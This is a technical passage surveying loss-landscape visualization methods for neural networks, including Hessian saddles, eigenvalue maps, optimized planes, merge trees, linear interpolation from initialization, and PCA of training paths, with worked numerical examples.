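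The ResNet-56 saddle is very shallow and is visible only in a zoomed-in plot. The network classified all its training images correctly, with a training loss of 0.00092. The loss is cross-entropy, which cannot be negative, so no direction could lower it by more than 0.00092. With a constant curvature of −16.4, the loss would fall to zero within a distance of about 0.01, so the downward curve has to level off by then.

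In DenseNet-121, at a distance of about 0.2 along the direction of negative curvature, the training loss is less than a tenth of both its value at the trained network and its lowest value on the random plane. SGD had therefore stopped well short of the lowest training loss nearby. The random plot does not show this much better fit to the training data, but the test loss there is high, so the point is not a better classifier.

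That doesn't always happen. In the 2024 chapter, Böttcher and Wheeler also fit small networks to 50 points from a smooth curve. For a two-layer network, moving about 0.04 along the negative direction lowers the training loss by more than 9% and the test loss by about 1%. For a ten-layer network, moving about 0.05 lowers the training loss by more than 26% and the test loss by about 6%. They note that further ordinary training might have achieved similar reductions.

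Hessian plots can also distort the landscape. An eigenvector has length 1, while a filter-normalized direction is about as long as the network's whole weight vector. The same numbers on the axes can stand for very different distances, so comparing steepness by eye between the two kinds of plot can mislead. Dinh and colleagues showed that the eigenvalues also change when the weights are rescaled without changing the function. If the gradient is zero, such a rescaling doesn't change the number of negative eigenvalues, so a saddle remains a saddle even though it may look shallower or steeper.

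Training also rarely ends at a point where the gradient is exactly zero, so "saddle" here means a point with a small gradient and curvatures of both signs.

### The map of eigenvalue ratios

To check the smooth-looking regions, Li and colleagues computed the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian at every point of the plotted planes. They then mapped the ratio of the smallest eigenvalue's magnitude to the largest's. The ratio was close to zero where the surfaces looked convex and much larger where they looked irregular. For DenseNet, it stayed below 1% over a large region. Li and colleagues concluded that the plots had not missed any major non-convex features.

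This is a much stronger check than the surface. It covers all directions at each point, because the smallest eigenvalue is the lowest curvature in any direction. It would reveal the 800-to-200 saddle, because the extreme eigenvalues there are −1 and +1, which makes the ratio 100%.

The map covers only points on the plane and describes only the immediate neighbourhood of each. It also doesn't show how many eigenvalues are negative. Suppose a Hessian has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 500 of −1. The ratio on the map would be a reassuring 0.1%, yet the loss falls along 500 of the 501 eigenvector directions. Random lines would do better in this case. Their average curvature is +500, but about 52% of them curve downward because they have too small a component along the one direction with positive curvature.

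For ResNet-56, the two papers hardly disagree about the facts. Böttcher and Wheeler found a ratio of 0.33%, which Li and colleagues would call insignificant. That seems the more useful description, given how little the loss can fall. For DenseNet, the papers report 5.6% at one trained network and less than 1% over a large region of a map. Both could be right, because the region need not include every point and separate training runs can end at different curvatures.

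The papers disagree about what a random plot can show. Li and colleagues trust the convex appearance once the ratios are small, and use the flatness of the plots to compare networks. Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using that flatness to predict test error, because large curvatures of opposite sign can cancel and make the plot look flat. The DenseNet result supports their more general warning, because the random plane did not show a tenfold drop in training loss.

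### Typical and worst-case directions in a language model

The loss can curve upward far more sharply in its steepest direction than in a typical one. Chen and colleagues computed curvatures for MultiBERTs, a set of BERT language models trained with different random seeds. For one seed, the largest eigenvalue rose from 5.53 to 24.11 between training steps 20,000 and 40,000, and the trace rose from 534 to 5,413.

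Along a random direction of length 1, the expected curvature is the trace divided by the number of parameters. The base version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, so the expected curvature at step 40,000 was roughly 0.00005. The curvature in the steepest direction was about 490,000 times as large at that step, and about 1.1 million times as large as the expected curvature at step 20,000.

For small steps from a point with zero gradient, the rise in loss grows with the square of the distance. At step 40,000, a random perturbation would therefore have to be about 700 times as long as one along the top Hessian eigenvector, the direction of highest curvature, to raise the loss equally. A model can thus tolerate a lot of random noise in its weights and still be very sensitive to a well-chosen change. Fine-tuning follows gradients instead of random directions, so a plot that looks flat along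 random directions is weak evidence that fine-tuning will leave the model's existing abilities intact. These figures are local, and over longer distances the top eigenvector may not be the direction that raises the loss most.

### Planes made to order

A researcher who can choose the plane freely can make it show almost anything. Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019), in *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, start with a black-and-white picture, usually shrunk to 50 by 50 pixels, and look for a plane whose loss surface reproduces it. They describe the plane by an origin and two axes, each a full list of network weights. Every pixel then corresponds to one network,

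w = origin + α · (right axis) + β · (up axis),

where α and β are the pixel's column and row. The training procedure adjusts the origin and both axes to lower the loss at the black pixels and raise it at the white ones. It keeps the axes perpendicular and equally long, and it also adjusts their length. The loss at white pixels counts only up to 2.5, because otherwise the procedure could score well by making the loss enormous everywhere.

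They used small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They report finding "literally, any pattern of an adequate size that we tried". On FashionMNIST, the patterns were almost identical in the training and test losses.

The network has about 150,000 parameters, so the plane's origin and two axes together provide about 450,000 adjustable numbers to fit a picture of 2,500 pixels. This makes the result less surprising, though the task is still not trivial, because each black pixel has to be a working classifier.

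Skorokhodov and Burtsev also tried to plant random patterns of 30 by 30 pixels in the loss landscapes of networks with and without batch normalization. The patterns were much harder to plant in networks with batch normalization, which they take as evidence that it makes the landscape smoother. The difficulty could also mean that their procedure works less well on such networks. Making the axes perpendicular turned many of the batch-normalization scale values negative, and they had to shift those values before the procedure would work at all.

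Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern*, prove that such planes exist for any bounded, smooth pattern in a large enough network. Their simplest construction has three steps:

1. Set all the first-layer weights to zero, so that the input has no effect and the network gives the same output for every example.
2. Use two of the first-layer biases, h₁ and h₂, as the coordinates of the plane.
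3. Choose the later layers so that the output, as a function of h₁ and h₂, gives the desired loss.

For example, suppose half the labels are 0, half are 1 and the loss is the squared error. If the network outputs p for every example, its average loss is

½p² + ½(1 − p)² = (p − ½)² + ¼.

To draw a pattern T(h₁, h₂), the later layers have to output p = ½ + √T. The loss is then T + ¼, the pattern raised by a constant. Large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function, so some setting of the later layers comes as close to this output as desired.

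The proof requires a first layer with at least as many neurons as the pattern has dimensions, later layers that can still approximate any function, and a loss that can take all the values in the pattern. It also works for convolutional networks, with the biases of the first convolutional layer as the coordinates. Because the inputs have no effect, the picture depends only on the proportion of each label in the data. It is the same on a test set with the same proportions, and even on a different data set. MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 all have ten equally common classes, so the same network would show the same picture on all of them.

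Every network in this construction ignores its input, so none is useful as a classifier. A second theorem removes this limitation. Some first-layer neurons carry the coordinates, and the rest pass on the input, keeping different inputs distinct. In the squared-error example, the later layers then output each example's correct label plus √T. Every example therefore has a loss of T, and where T is zero the network's outputs match the labels exactly. The general version also requires a loss that can be inverted smoothly, so that the later layers can produce a chosen loss on each example. The pattern can then include a point whose loss is as close as desired to the lowest possible value. This is closer to what Skorokhodov and Burtsev found, because their black pixels were working classifiers, but the second theorem doesn't guarantee that the picture will carry over to test data, as the first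 did.

Czarnecki and colleagues also argue that finding such a plane is no harder than ordinary training, because it amounts to training the later layers on a different target. They therefore warn that networks trained to have a pleasant shape on a low-dimensional slice might acquire it without any change in how they handle their inputs.

These results prove that strange slices exist but not that training ever comes near them. Random plots can still be informative, because a random draw has practically no chance of hitting such a slice. In the 800-to-200 example, the most extreme of 1,000 random lines would typically have a curvature of about 455 or 745 instead of 600. An optimized direction of the same length could have any curvature from about −1,000 to 1,000. Picking the best-looking of several random planes is bad practice, but it has limited effect when many eigenvalues contribute to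 the curvature. A picture whose directions were optimized for appearance is very weak evidence on its own.

### Merge trees and more dimensions

A program can find the basins of a five-dimensional surface and work out how they connect, even though nobody can draw the surface. If water rises through the landscape, a new pool appears at each minimum, and two pools join when the water reaches the lowest pass between them. A merge tree records these events, with a branch for each minimum and a fork wherever pools join. A minimum's persistence is the height from it to the pass where its pool joins a deeper one. Persistence is high for deep, well-separated basins and low for small dimples. A persistence barcode shows these heights as bars.

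Chen and colleagues built Landscaper, a software package that computes these summaries. It finds the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, usually two to five, evaluates the loss on a grid spanning them, and builds the merge tree from that grid. In networks trained to predict the outcomes of chemical reactions, they found basins that looked separate in three dimensions but belonged to one connected valley in five. This happened when the leading eigenvalues were similar in size, while adding dimensions changed very little when one eigenvalue dominated.

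Every path in the three-dimensional region is also available in the five-dimensional one, so adding dimensions can only lower the barrier between two points or leave it the same. A barrier that disappears in five dimensions was therefore only apparent. Chen and colleagues' further claim that the method distinguishes such artifacts from genuine obstacles to training doesn't follow, because a barrier that survives in five dimensions could still disappear if more dimensions were added.

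Another limitation is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 11 points per axis, a two-dimensional grid requires 121 evaluations of the loss and a five-dimensional grid requires 161,051. With 51 points per axis, five dimensions would require about 345 million. On one graphics processor, Chen and colleagues needed 73 seconds for a two-dimensional landscape and 927 seconds for a three-dimensional one. Higher-dimensional grids therefore have to be coarser, and a coarse grid can miss a narrow ridge and make two separate basins look connected.

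Landscaper also reduces each merge tree to one number, the saddle-minimum average distance, or SMAD:

SMAD = average over minima of (p/R) · (w/N).

Here p is the persistence of a minimum, R is the range of the loss on the grid, w is the number of grid points in the minimum's basin and N is the number of points in the whole grid. Chen and colleagues interpret a low SMAD as a smooth landscape. Removing the skip connections from ResNet-20 raised the average SMAD about fortyfold, although the surfaces that Li and colleagues plotted at this depth looked much the same with and without skip connections. Without skip connections, the standard deviation of SMAD across seeds was larger than its mean.

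In the MultiBERT model, SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065 between steps 20,000 and 40,000, while both the largest eigenvalue and the trace rose sharply. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model moved into a steeper but simpler basin. The contour plots also look smoother, but the fall in SMAD is weaker evidence than it seems. Steeper basin walls increase R, so bumps of the same height count for less. Adding many tiny dimples can also lower SMAD, because each adds almost nothing to the sum but counts fully in the average. The plots also used only two eigenvectors and an 11-by-11 grid, with new eigenvectors at each checkpoint, so the two SMAD values describe different planes.

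Topological summaries depend on the chosen directions, and using only the directions of highest curvature can hide connections between solutions. In the ring-shaped valley (x² + y² − 1)², the direction of highest curvature at the solution (1, 0) is x, and a merge tree along that line has two branches. Adding y reduces the tree to one branch, but a method that ranks directions by curvature would add y last because its Hessian eigenvalue at (1, 0) is 0.

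## The straight line from initialization to the trained network

A random plane contains almost none of the displacement from the start of a training run to its end. The simplest slice that contains all of it is the straight line between the two points. If θ₀ is the list of initial weights and θ₁ the list of trained ones, the plot shows

f(a) = L((1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁)

as a goes from 0 to 1. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, used this plot to look for obstacles that training has to overcome. A learning curve, which plots the loss against training time, can't settle that question. When it stays level for a long time, the run could be stuck in a flat region or working its way around a large obstacle.

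### Smooth slopes in the first experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues examined seven models that did well on benchmarks of the time. Most were fully connected networks, with several activation functions among them, that classified the handwritten digits in MNIST. The others included a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a recurrent network that predicts text, and the MP-DBM, a generative model that can also classify digits.

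For the fully connected networks, the training loss fell smoothly along the whole line. Apart from a flat stretch near a = 0, the curves looked nearly convex. To check for small bumps between the plotted points, the team evaluated one network at 200 points along the line, 200 more in the first 1% and another 200 in the last 1%. They found no bumps. The recurrent network's curve had no obstacles either.

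Two models did have bumps. The convolutional network had a wide, low one near the start, perhaps only because its initial weights were too large. The MP-DBM had a second local minimum with high loss partway along the line, but training took a path far around it.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that SGD succeeds on many tasks because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize". Anyone who knew the right direction could train such a network with a coarse search along one line. They blamed slow training on more ordinary problems, such as noisy gradients and curvatures of very different sizes. They also noted that they had studied only networks that performed very well, possibly because other researchers had already searched for settings in which SGD worked.

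Their simplest model has the same features and can be analyzed by hand. It multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is the squared error (1 − w₁w₂)². On the line from (0, 0) to the solution (1, 1), both weights equal a, so the loss is (1 − a²)². The loss is flat at a = 0, because the origin is a saddle point, and then falls to zero at a = 1. It is convex only beyond about a = 0.58.

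### Plateaus and bumps in larger networks

In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) repeated the experiment with three runs each of four image classifiers. He measured loss and error at 100 points on each line. He used test data because the training set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was too large to evaluate that often.

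On MNIST, the curve again looked approximately convex. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line, and the error stayed at the level of random guessing until close to the end. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the loss did not drop at any point before the trained network itself. Apart from slight rises in the ResNet curves, the loss never increased.

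Frankle then drew lines to the final weights from later points in each run. Bumps appeared after very little training and disappeared again later:

| Network | Data | Iterations in the run | Bump on lines from about iteration | No bump after about iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 62,560 | 16 | 8,000 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 62,560 | 16 | 2,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 112,590 | 256 | 50,000 |

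Research on this line often uses "barrier" for any rise in the loss on the way to the trained network. "Bump" is a safer word, because the loss barrier defined for pairs of solutions can be large even if the loss never rises. For example, if the loss stays at 2.3 until a = 0.9 and then drops to 0, it never rises, but at a = 0.9 it is about 2.1 above the linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends.

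Frankle offers two explanations for the bumps. SGD may make poor early choices that leave the rest of training harder than necessary, or the line from initialization may look smooth only because the untrained network is so bad. The second explanation fits the plateaus well. If networks in the middle of the line perform no better than chance, there is no bump as long as the starting network also performs at chance. After a few steps of training, the starting network has a lower loss, so a middle that is still at chance level shows up as a bump, even without any new obstacle in the landscape.

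### Training choices that break the steady fall

Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, studied when the loss falls all the way along the line. A run has the monotonic linear interpolation property if f(a) never increases between a = 0 and a = 1. They measured violations as the largest rise from any point on the line to any later point, usually evaluating the loss at 50 steps. For networks with batch normalization, they recomputed the running averages at every step from a full pass through the training data.

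They trained many classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at learning rates from 0.001 to 3, and kept the runs that reached a training loss below 0.1. Adding up their results across learning rates gives these numbers of runs with bumps:

| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| With batch normalization | 40 of 180 (22%) | 99 of 130 (76%) |
| Without batch normalization | 4 of 84 (5%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |

Learning rate confounds the comparison between columns, because it strongly affects how often bumps appear and different learning rates contributed different numbers of successful runs. With SGD, no run at a learning rate of 0.03 or below had a bump, while 71% of those at 1.0 did. With Adam and batch normalization, the share rose from 17% at 0.001 to 100% at 0.03 and above.

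Initialization also affects whether the loss has bumps along the line. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and batch normalization, 14 of 26 runs had bumps. When Lucas and colleagues initialized each residual block to pass its input through unchanged, none of 26 runs did.

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard used Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 to train small networks to solve a differential equation. They found no bumps in any of 60 runs, even when they made the initial weights five times as large as usual. Lucas and colleagues also found no bumps in 24 runs with the same optimizer and learning rate and no batch normalization.

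Lucas and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees a steady fall in the loss. For a single example, the network's outputs trace a curve as the weights move along the line. If the curve ends at the correct output and turns through less than 90 degrees in total, the squared error falls steadily. This is because a curve that moves away from its target must turn at least 90 degrees to get back to it. The condition is not necessary, since a curve that spirals inward gets steadily closer to the target however much it turns. In the experiments, the average output curve often turned more than 90 degrees without producing a bump in the loss, but more turning went with larger bumps.

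Networks whose weights moved further during training tended to have more turning and more bumps. Large learning rates, Adam and batch normalization all increased this distance, so Lucas and colleagues suggested that longer distances make bumps more likely.

In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. If traveling further from initialization made a bump more likely, the run at 0.1 should have been the most likely to have one, because it traveled furthest. But its loss fell steadily along the line, as it did at 0.001. The loss did not fall steadily at 0.01. Distance may still be a useful warning sign within one family of networks, but it doesn't determine the shape of the curve.

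### Why the curve stays flat in deep networks

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the long plateaus to how weights and biases combine. Suppose the initial weights are close to zero and the biases start at zero. A fraction a of the way along the line, the network has roughly a times the trained weights and exactly a times the trained biases. A signal passing through r layers is multiplied by a in each, so the weights' contribution to the output is aʳ times its final size. A bias in the last layer passes through no further weights, so its contribution is reduced only by a factor of a.

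At a = 0.8 along the line, the weight signal in a ten-layer network is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its final size, while the bias is 80% of its final size.

This can keep the error at the level of guessing. Suppose a ten-layer network has two equally common classes and a last-layer bias that gives class 2 a 1-point advantage. For images of class 1, the trained weights give class 1 a 5-point advantage, so the trained network classifies them correctly by a margin of 4 points. At a = 0.8, the weights contribute only about 0.54 points and the bias 0.8, so the network picks class 2. It picks class 1 for these images only when 5a¹⁰ exceeds a, at about a = 0.84. Below that, it assigns every image to class 2 and has an error of 50%. With three layers, the change would come at about a = 0.45.

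The loss has a plateau for a slightly different reason. When the weight signal is tiny, the outputs are almost the same for every input, so the loss can't be much lower than it would be from guessing on a data set with equally common classes. This happens even without biases, but the error behaves differently in that case, because shrinking all the output scores by the same factor doesn't change which is highest. A bias-free network with near-zero initial weights would already predict nearly the same labels at a = 0.2 as at the end of the line, even though its loss would still be high.

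Wang and colleagues tested this with a ten-layer fully connected network on MNIST and a VGG-16 without batch normalization on CIFAR-100. Removing the biases made the error plateau much shorter but barely changed the loss curve. Extra layers or smaller initial weights lengthened both plateaus. Training succeeded in every case.

In their most informative experiment, they changed only the plotting rule, multiplying the trained biases in each layer by the power of a that matches the weight signal at that depth. The two endpoints and the training run stayed the same, but the error plateau became much shorter. The plateau's length therefore depends partly on interpolating every parameter at the same rate, a plotting choice unrelated to how hard the network was to train.

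The explanation requires biases that differ between classes, which is surprising when every class is equally common. Wang and colleagues trace the difference to the order in which the network learns the classes. Gradient descent lowers a class's bias when the average probability that the network assigns to the class exceeds its share of the data. Suppose a network has learned one of ten classes and still assigns equal probabilities to all ten on images of the other nine. It gives the learned class a probability of about 1 on a tenth of the images and 0.1 on the rest, an average of 0.19, so the bias of that class falls. Each of the other classes averages 0.09, so their biases rise. The class learned last ends up with the largest bias. Small experiments with two and three classes of digits were consistent with this, although in other experiments the order of the biases did not always match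 the order of learning exactly.

The proof assumes small initial weights, but the CIFAR-100 experiments also had plateaus with standard initialization. Batch normalization leaves a bigger gap between the proof and experiments. It cancels the overall size of a filter's weights, so the factor of aʳ doesn't carry over directly, yet Vlaar and Frankle found a plateau in a ResNet-18 that used it.

### The curve's shape and test accuracy

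Lucas and colleagues found no clear relationship between the shape of the line and how good the trained network is, which suggests that an obstacle-free line doesn't mean training went well. On MNIST, networks with bumps along the line had an average test accuracy of 96.94%, compared with 97.14% for those without. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the averages were 75.83% with bumps and 76.99% without.

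Vlaar and Frankle took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and changed one or two things at a time, usually averaging ten runs. With their standard settings, which included a weight decay of 0.0005, the test loss had a long plateau. Some of the changes had these effects:

| Change | Test loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights trained on ImageNet | steady fall | higher |
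| Train on fewer images | steady fall | lower |
| Reduce weight decay to 0.0001 | steady fall | lower |
| Increase weight decay above 0.0005 | plateau | lower |
| Remove batch normalization | no bump | lower |

Loss can fall steadily along the line to a better network or a worse one, so the curve is a poor guide for choosing between networks.

Without weight decay, the loss along this line had a bump in some runs. Vlaar and Frankle started new runs from the weights at the top of each bump. These runs began at a higher loss than usual, but they trained faster, reached higher test accuracy and had no bumps along their own lines.

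They also moved one block of layers at a time from its initial to its final weights, while keeping the others at their trained values. The loss had bumps along the line for some blocks and fell steadily for others, even though it did neither along the line for the whole network. Lowering the initial learning rate for the blocks with bumps removed the bumps but made the trained network substantially less accurate.

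These results rule out the curve as a measure of quality, but they don't directly refute Goodfellow and colleagues, whose claim was about how easy it is to reduce the training loss. Training on fewer images makes the training loss easier to reduce and usually lowers test accuracy. Vlaar and Frankle acknowledge that "easy to optimize" has no agreed definition.

### From a smooth line to easy training

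If the loss never rises along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones, then a downhill path connects them. Concluding that training was easy requires several more assumptions.

The loss along the line can be very different from the loss the run encountered, because the optimizer doesn't follow the line. For one MNIST network, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the loss between the line and the actual run, and found a low but steep wall that kept SGD in a narrow canyon. For the MP-DBM, the line crossed an obstacle that the run never came near. Lucas and colleagues also drew lines to a trained network from 15 random starting points that had played no part in its training. The curves behaved like the original one, so the original can't contain much information about the run that trained the network.

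The line can be drawn only after training has determined its endpoint, so it doesn't support another premise, that the optimizer could have found the direction. A random guess would be almost perpendicular to the right direction. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a function that combines an easy variable and an NP-hard problem, meaning one that no known method solves efficiently in every case. If the easy variable starts far enough from its best value, the loss along the line to the global minimum is convex and falls all the way, but drawing that line requires first solving the NP-hard problem.

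The choice of runs also ensures that the loss falls overall along the line. Goodfellow and colleagues picked successful networks, and Lucas and colleagues discarded runs that ended with a high loss, so every curve starts near the loss of random guessing and ends low.

Even if the optimizer followed the line and the loss fell steadily, training could still take a very long time. For example, suppose a chain of ten weights should multiply to 1, with squared error as the loss and every weight starting at 0.1. Gradient descent changes all ten equally, so it moves exactly along the straight line to the solution where every weight is 1, and the loss falls at every step. But at the start, the gradient for each weight is about twice the product of the other nine, or 0.000000002 in magnitude. With a learning rate of 0.05, training takes about 125 million steps, compared with a little over 300 if the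 weights start at 0.5.

A bump on the line also doesn't imply that training was hard. Wang and colleagues give an example that is essentially the ring-shaped valley (x² + y² − 1)² with its floor tilted toward a lowest point at (0, −1). From almost anywhere, gradient descent drops into the valley and follows it around to the bottom. But for a run that starts near (0, 1), the straight line to the solution crosses the central hill, and the loss along it rises from about −0.67 to about 0 before falling to −1.33. Lucas and colleagues likewise report that their neural networks with bumps trained without significant difficulty.

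A straight line can be a better guide when its direction comes from early in the run instead of from the end. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. It takes the change in the weights over the first 300 steps and extends it in a straight line. Performance on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, improved until the line reached the position predicted for about step 900, then declined. But these runs start from a model that already works, so they are not evidence about the first steps from random weights, where Frankle found the bumps.

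## Drawing the path that training takes

A straight line from the first weights to the last leaves out the path training took between them. To show that path, researchers save the weights at regular intervals and plot each checkpoint on a plane. A random plane shows almost none of the motion, because its directions are almost perpendicular to it. Li and colleagues had to magnify the axes of such a plot enormously before any movement showed, and the path then looked like random jitter. When they replaced one random direction with the line from start to finish, the path looked misleadingly straight, because the other random axis still captured almost none of the sideways motion.

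### Choosing the plane from the checkpoints

Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the plane in which the checkpoints spread out the most. Li and colleagues save the weights after every epoch and subtract the final weights θₙ from each checkpoint, which gives the matrix

M = [θ₀ − θₙ; θ₁ − θₙ; …; θₙ₋₁ − θₙ].

The matrix has one row per epoch and one column per weight. From here on, n counts epochs or steps instead of parameters. The first principal component is the direction along which the rows vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. For the small-batch and large-batch VGG-9 networks, the first two components accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variance.

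The contour lines show the exact loss on a plane through the final weights, and the path shows checkpoints projected perpendicularly onto that plane. Most checkpoints lie off the plane, so the contours generally don't show their actual loss.

Early in training, the paths crossed the contours at right angles, as expected of a path heading straight downhill. Later, with small batches and weight decay, they ran nearly parallel to the contours and seemed to orbit the solution, until a cut in the learning rate produced a kink. Li and colleagues concluded that training paths are very low-dimensional and linked this to the wide, nearly convex regions in their surface plots.

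### What PCA makes of a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the same method produces for a random walk, which has no destination. Their walk takes n independent steps with mean zero, in a space with far more than n dimensions. The steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so if each has length 1, the squared distance between two points on the walk is about the number of steps between them. These distances determine the PCA result, so practically every such walk gives the same picture.

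Along component k, the position after t steps follows the curve cos(πkt/n), with a variance proportional to 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so component k has a share of

6/(π²k²).

The first principal component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. Together they account for 76%, which the paper rounds up to about 80%. The first 12 components account for 95%.

The formula is correct, but one line of the published derivation is wrong. Summed over the walk, the squared deviations along component k come to about n²/(π²k²). The paper divides this by a total of n(n + 1)/2, which would make the shares add up to a third. That total uses distances from the start of the walk, whereas PCA uses distances from the average position. The correct total is (n² − 1)/6, which gives 6/(π²k²) when n is large. The paper gets the same result by requiring the shares to add up to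 1, and a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched it closely.

A share of 76% is well inside the range that Li and colleagues found. If a program measured everything from the final weights, as the rows of M do, without subtracting the average, the share for a random walk would rise to 90% (81% plus 9%), the top of their range. So the shares alone are no evidence that training is low-dimensional.

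The random walk's 1,000 steps go in 1,000 nearly perpendicular directions, so its path is about as far from low-dimensional as possible. Yet the plane that PCA fits to it captures 76% of the variance in position, though only about 0.2% of the squared length of an average step. This is because PCA picks out slow drifts in position, which occur in any path made of accumulated steps.

The smooth shapes in these plots can also mislead. Because cos 2a = 2cos² a − 1, plotting a random walk's second component against its first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give other Lissajous curves, the figures that two perpendicular oscillations trace. The parabola turns at the walk's halfway point even though the walk's behaviour doesn't change there, so a similar turn in a plot of a training run may not mean that the optimizer changed course.

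### Telling training apart from a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested their formula on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. The network had about 25 million parameters, so they projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions, then ran PCA on 1,500 consecutive steps from the beginning, middle and end of training. The variances of the components mostly matched those of a random walk, except that the first was too large, especially at the end of training. The paths from the middle of training looked almost identical to a random walk's. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein describe the result as a random walk with drift, which is a constant push in one direction.

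Even a weak drift can raise the first component's share. If each of 1,000 steps combines a random part of length 1 with a constant push of length 0.045, the share rises from 61% without the push to about 80%, and the first two components together account for about 88%. This happens because the random parts mostly cancel out while the push accumulates. A large first component is therefore evidence of a persistent direction, but not evidence that most of the movement is in that direction.

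A low share can mean that the run has settled around a solution. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyzed a random walk in a bowl, where each step pulls the walker back by a fraction α of its distance from the bottom. A walker that starts at the bottom wanders freely for a while, then stays about 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths from it. With α = 0.01, the walker reaches that distance, about seven step lengths, after roughly 50 steps. In high dimensions, it almost never returns to the bottom. The variance then spreads more evenly over the components, as it did for a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 by the middle of training. The orbits that Li and colleagues saw may be the same effect.

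If the bowl is steeper in some directions than others, the walk moves furthest in the flattest ones, so those directions dominate the PCA plot.

Other measurements distinguish a random walk from a steady drift better than the shares do. Distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps under a steady drift, but only with its square root in a random walk. Another test is to train twice from the same checkpoint with the batches in different orders. Two pure random walks would move in nearly perpendicular directions, while a shared drift would take both runs the same way.

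The most direct way to test whether training is low-dimensional is to confine it to a few fixed directions and see whether it still works. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) does this with directions taken from the derivatives of the trained weights with respect to the initial ones. Training worked in about 300 directions along which it normally shrinks small differences between starting points, and in about 1,000 along which it amplifies them. It needed about 4,000 directions when they were ones along which training leaves those differences almost unchanged. So a small subspace can be enough for a given network, but these subspaces have hundreds of dimensions rather than two, and finding them requires information from a completed training run.

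### Where the gradient points and where the loss falls

PCA describes where the weights have been, which may differ from where the gradient points. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied the gradient in classifiers whose Hessian has a few large positive eigenvalues, about one per class, and a mass of small ones. They measured how much of the gradient g lies in the top subspace, the space spanned by the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes:

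‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖².

This fraction started small but soon came close to 1 in a fully connected network on MNIST and in a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so ten directions contained nearly the whole gradient. The top subspace changed little after the first hundred or so steps, while the space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

For a small enough step, the loss falls by the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so discarding the small part of the gradient outside the top subspace should make little difference. Gur-Ari and colleagues cautiously inferred that learning "may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace".

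Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this directly in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*. They trained small networks with ordinary SGD until a smoothed measure of the gradient's alignment with the top subspace exceeded 0.95. They then compared ordinary SGD with two altered versions, recomputing the top subspace at every step. The version that kept only the part of each update inside the top subspace stopped reducing the training loss, which slowly rose in the long run. The version that removed that part reduced the loss as well as ordinary SGD did.

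The result held for a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences. These networks still had much to learn at the switch. The convolutional network's training accuracy, for example, was only about 53% at that point.

The 0.95 threshold is a ratio of lengths, not squared lengths, so the part of the gradient outside the top subspace could still have up to 31% of the gradient's length. That makes the remaining part's success a little less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the top part achieved nothing.

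SGD noise explains it. When Song and colleagues switched to exact gradients, the alignment almost disappeared, and it came back as soon as they switched to SGD again. Yet runs with and without noise followed nearly the same path. They reproduce this with a loss of two parameters,

L = ½(1000x² + y²),

which is a valley with steep walls in the x direction and a gently sloping floor in the y direction. At (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely at the wall. But the loss there is 0.175, of which only 0.05 comes from x. Moving straight to the floor would leave the other 0.125 untouched.

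SGD can't get even that 0.05. With their learning rate of 0.0001, each step shrinks x by a tenth, and the batch noise then shifts it by 0.01y in a random direction. These effects balance when x is typically about 0.023y. At that distance, the gradient is 23 times as steep across the valley as along it, but the average loss from x now falls only if y does. The argument from small steps ignores this noise. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) makes the same point more generally for quadratic losses and gives exact limits on the step sizes at which each kind of confined update lowers the expected loss.

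Later experiments agree with Song and colleagues. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026), several machines train separate copies of a network and periodically average them. Confining the averaged updates to the top subspace made training stall or diverge, while removing the part in that subspace left training about as fast as before. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the part of each update in the top subspace hardly affected how fast the loss fell, while rescaling the rest affected it markedly.

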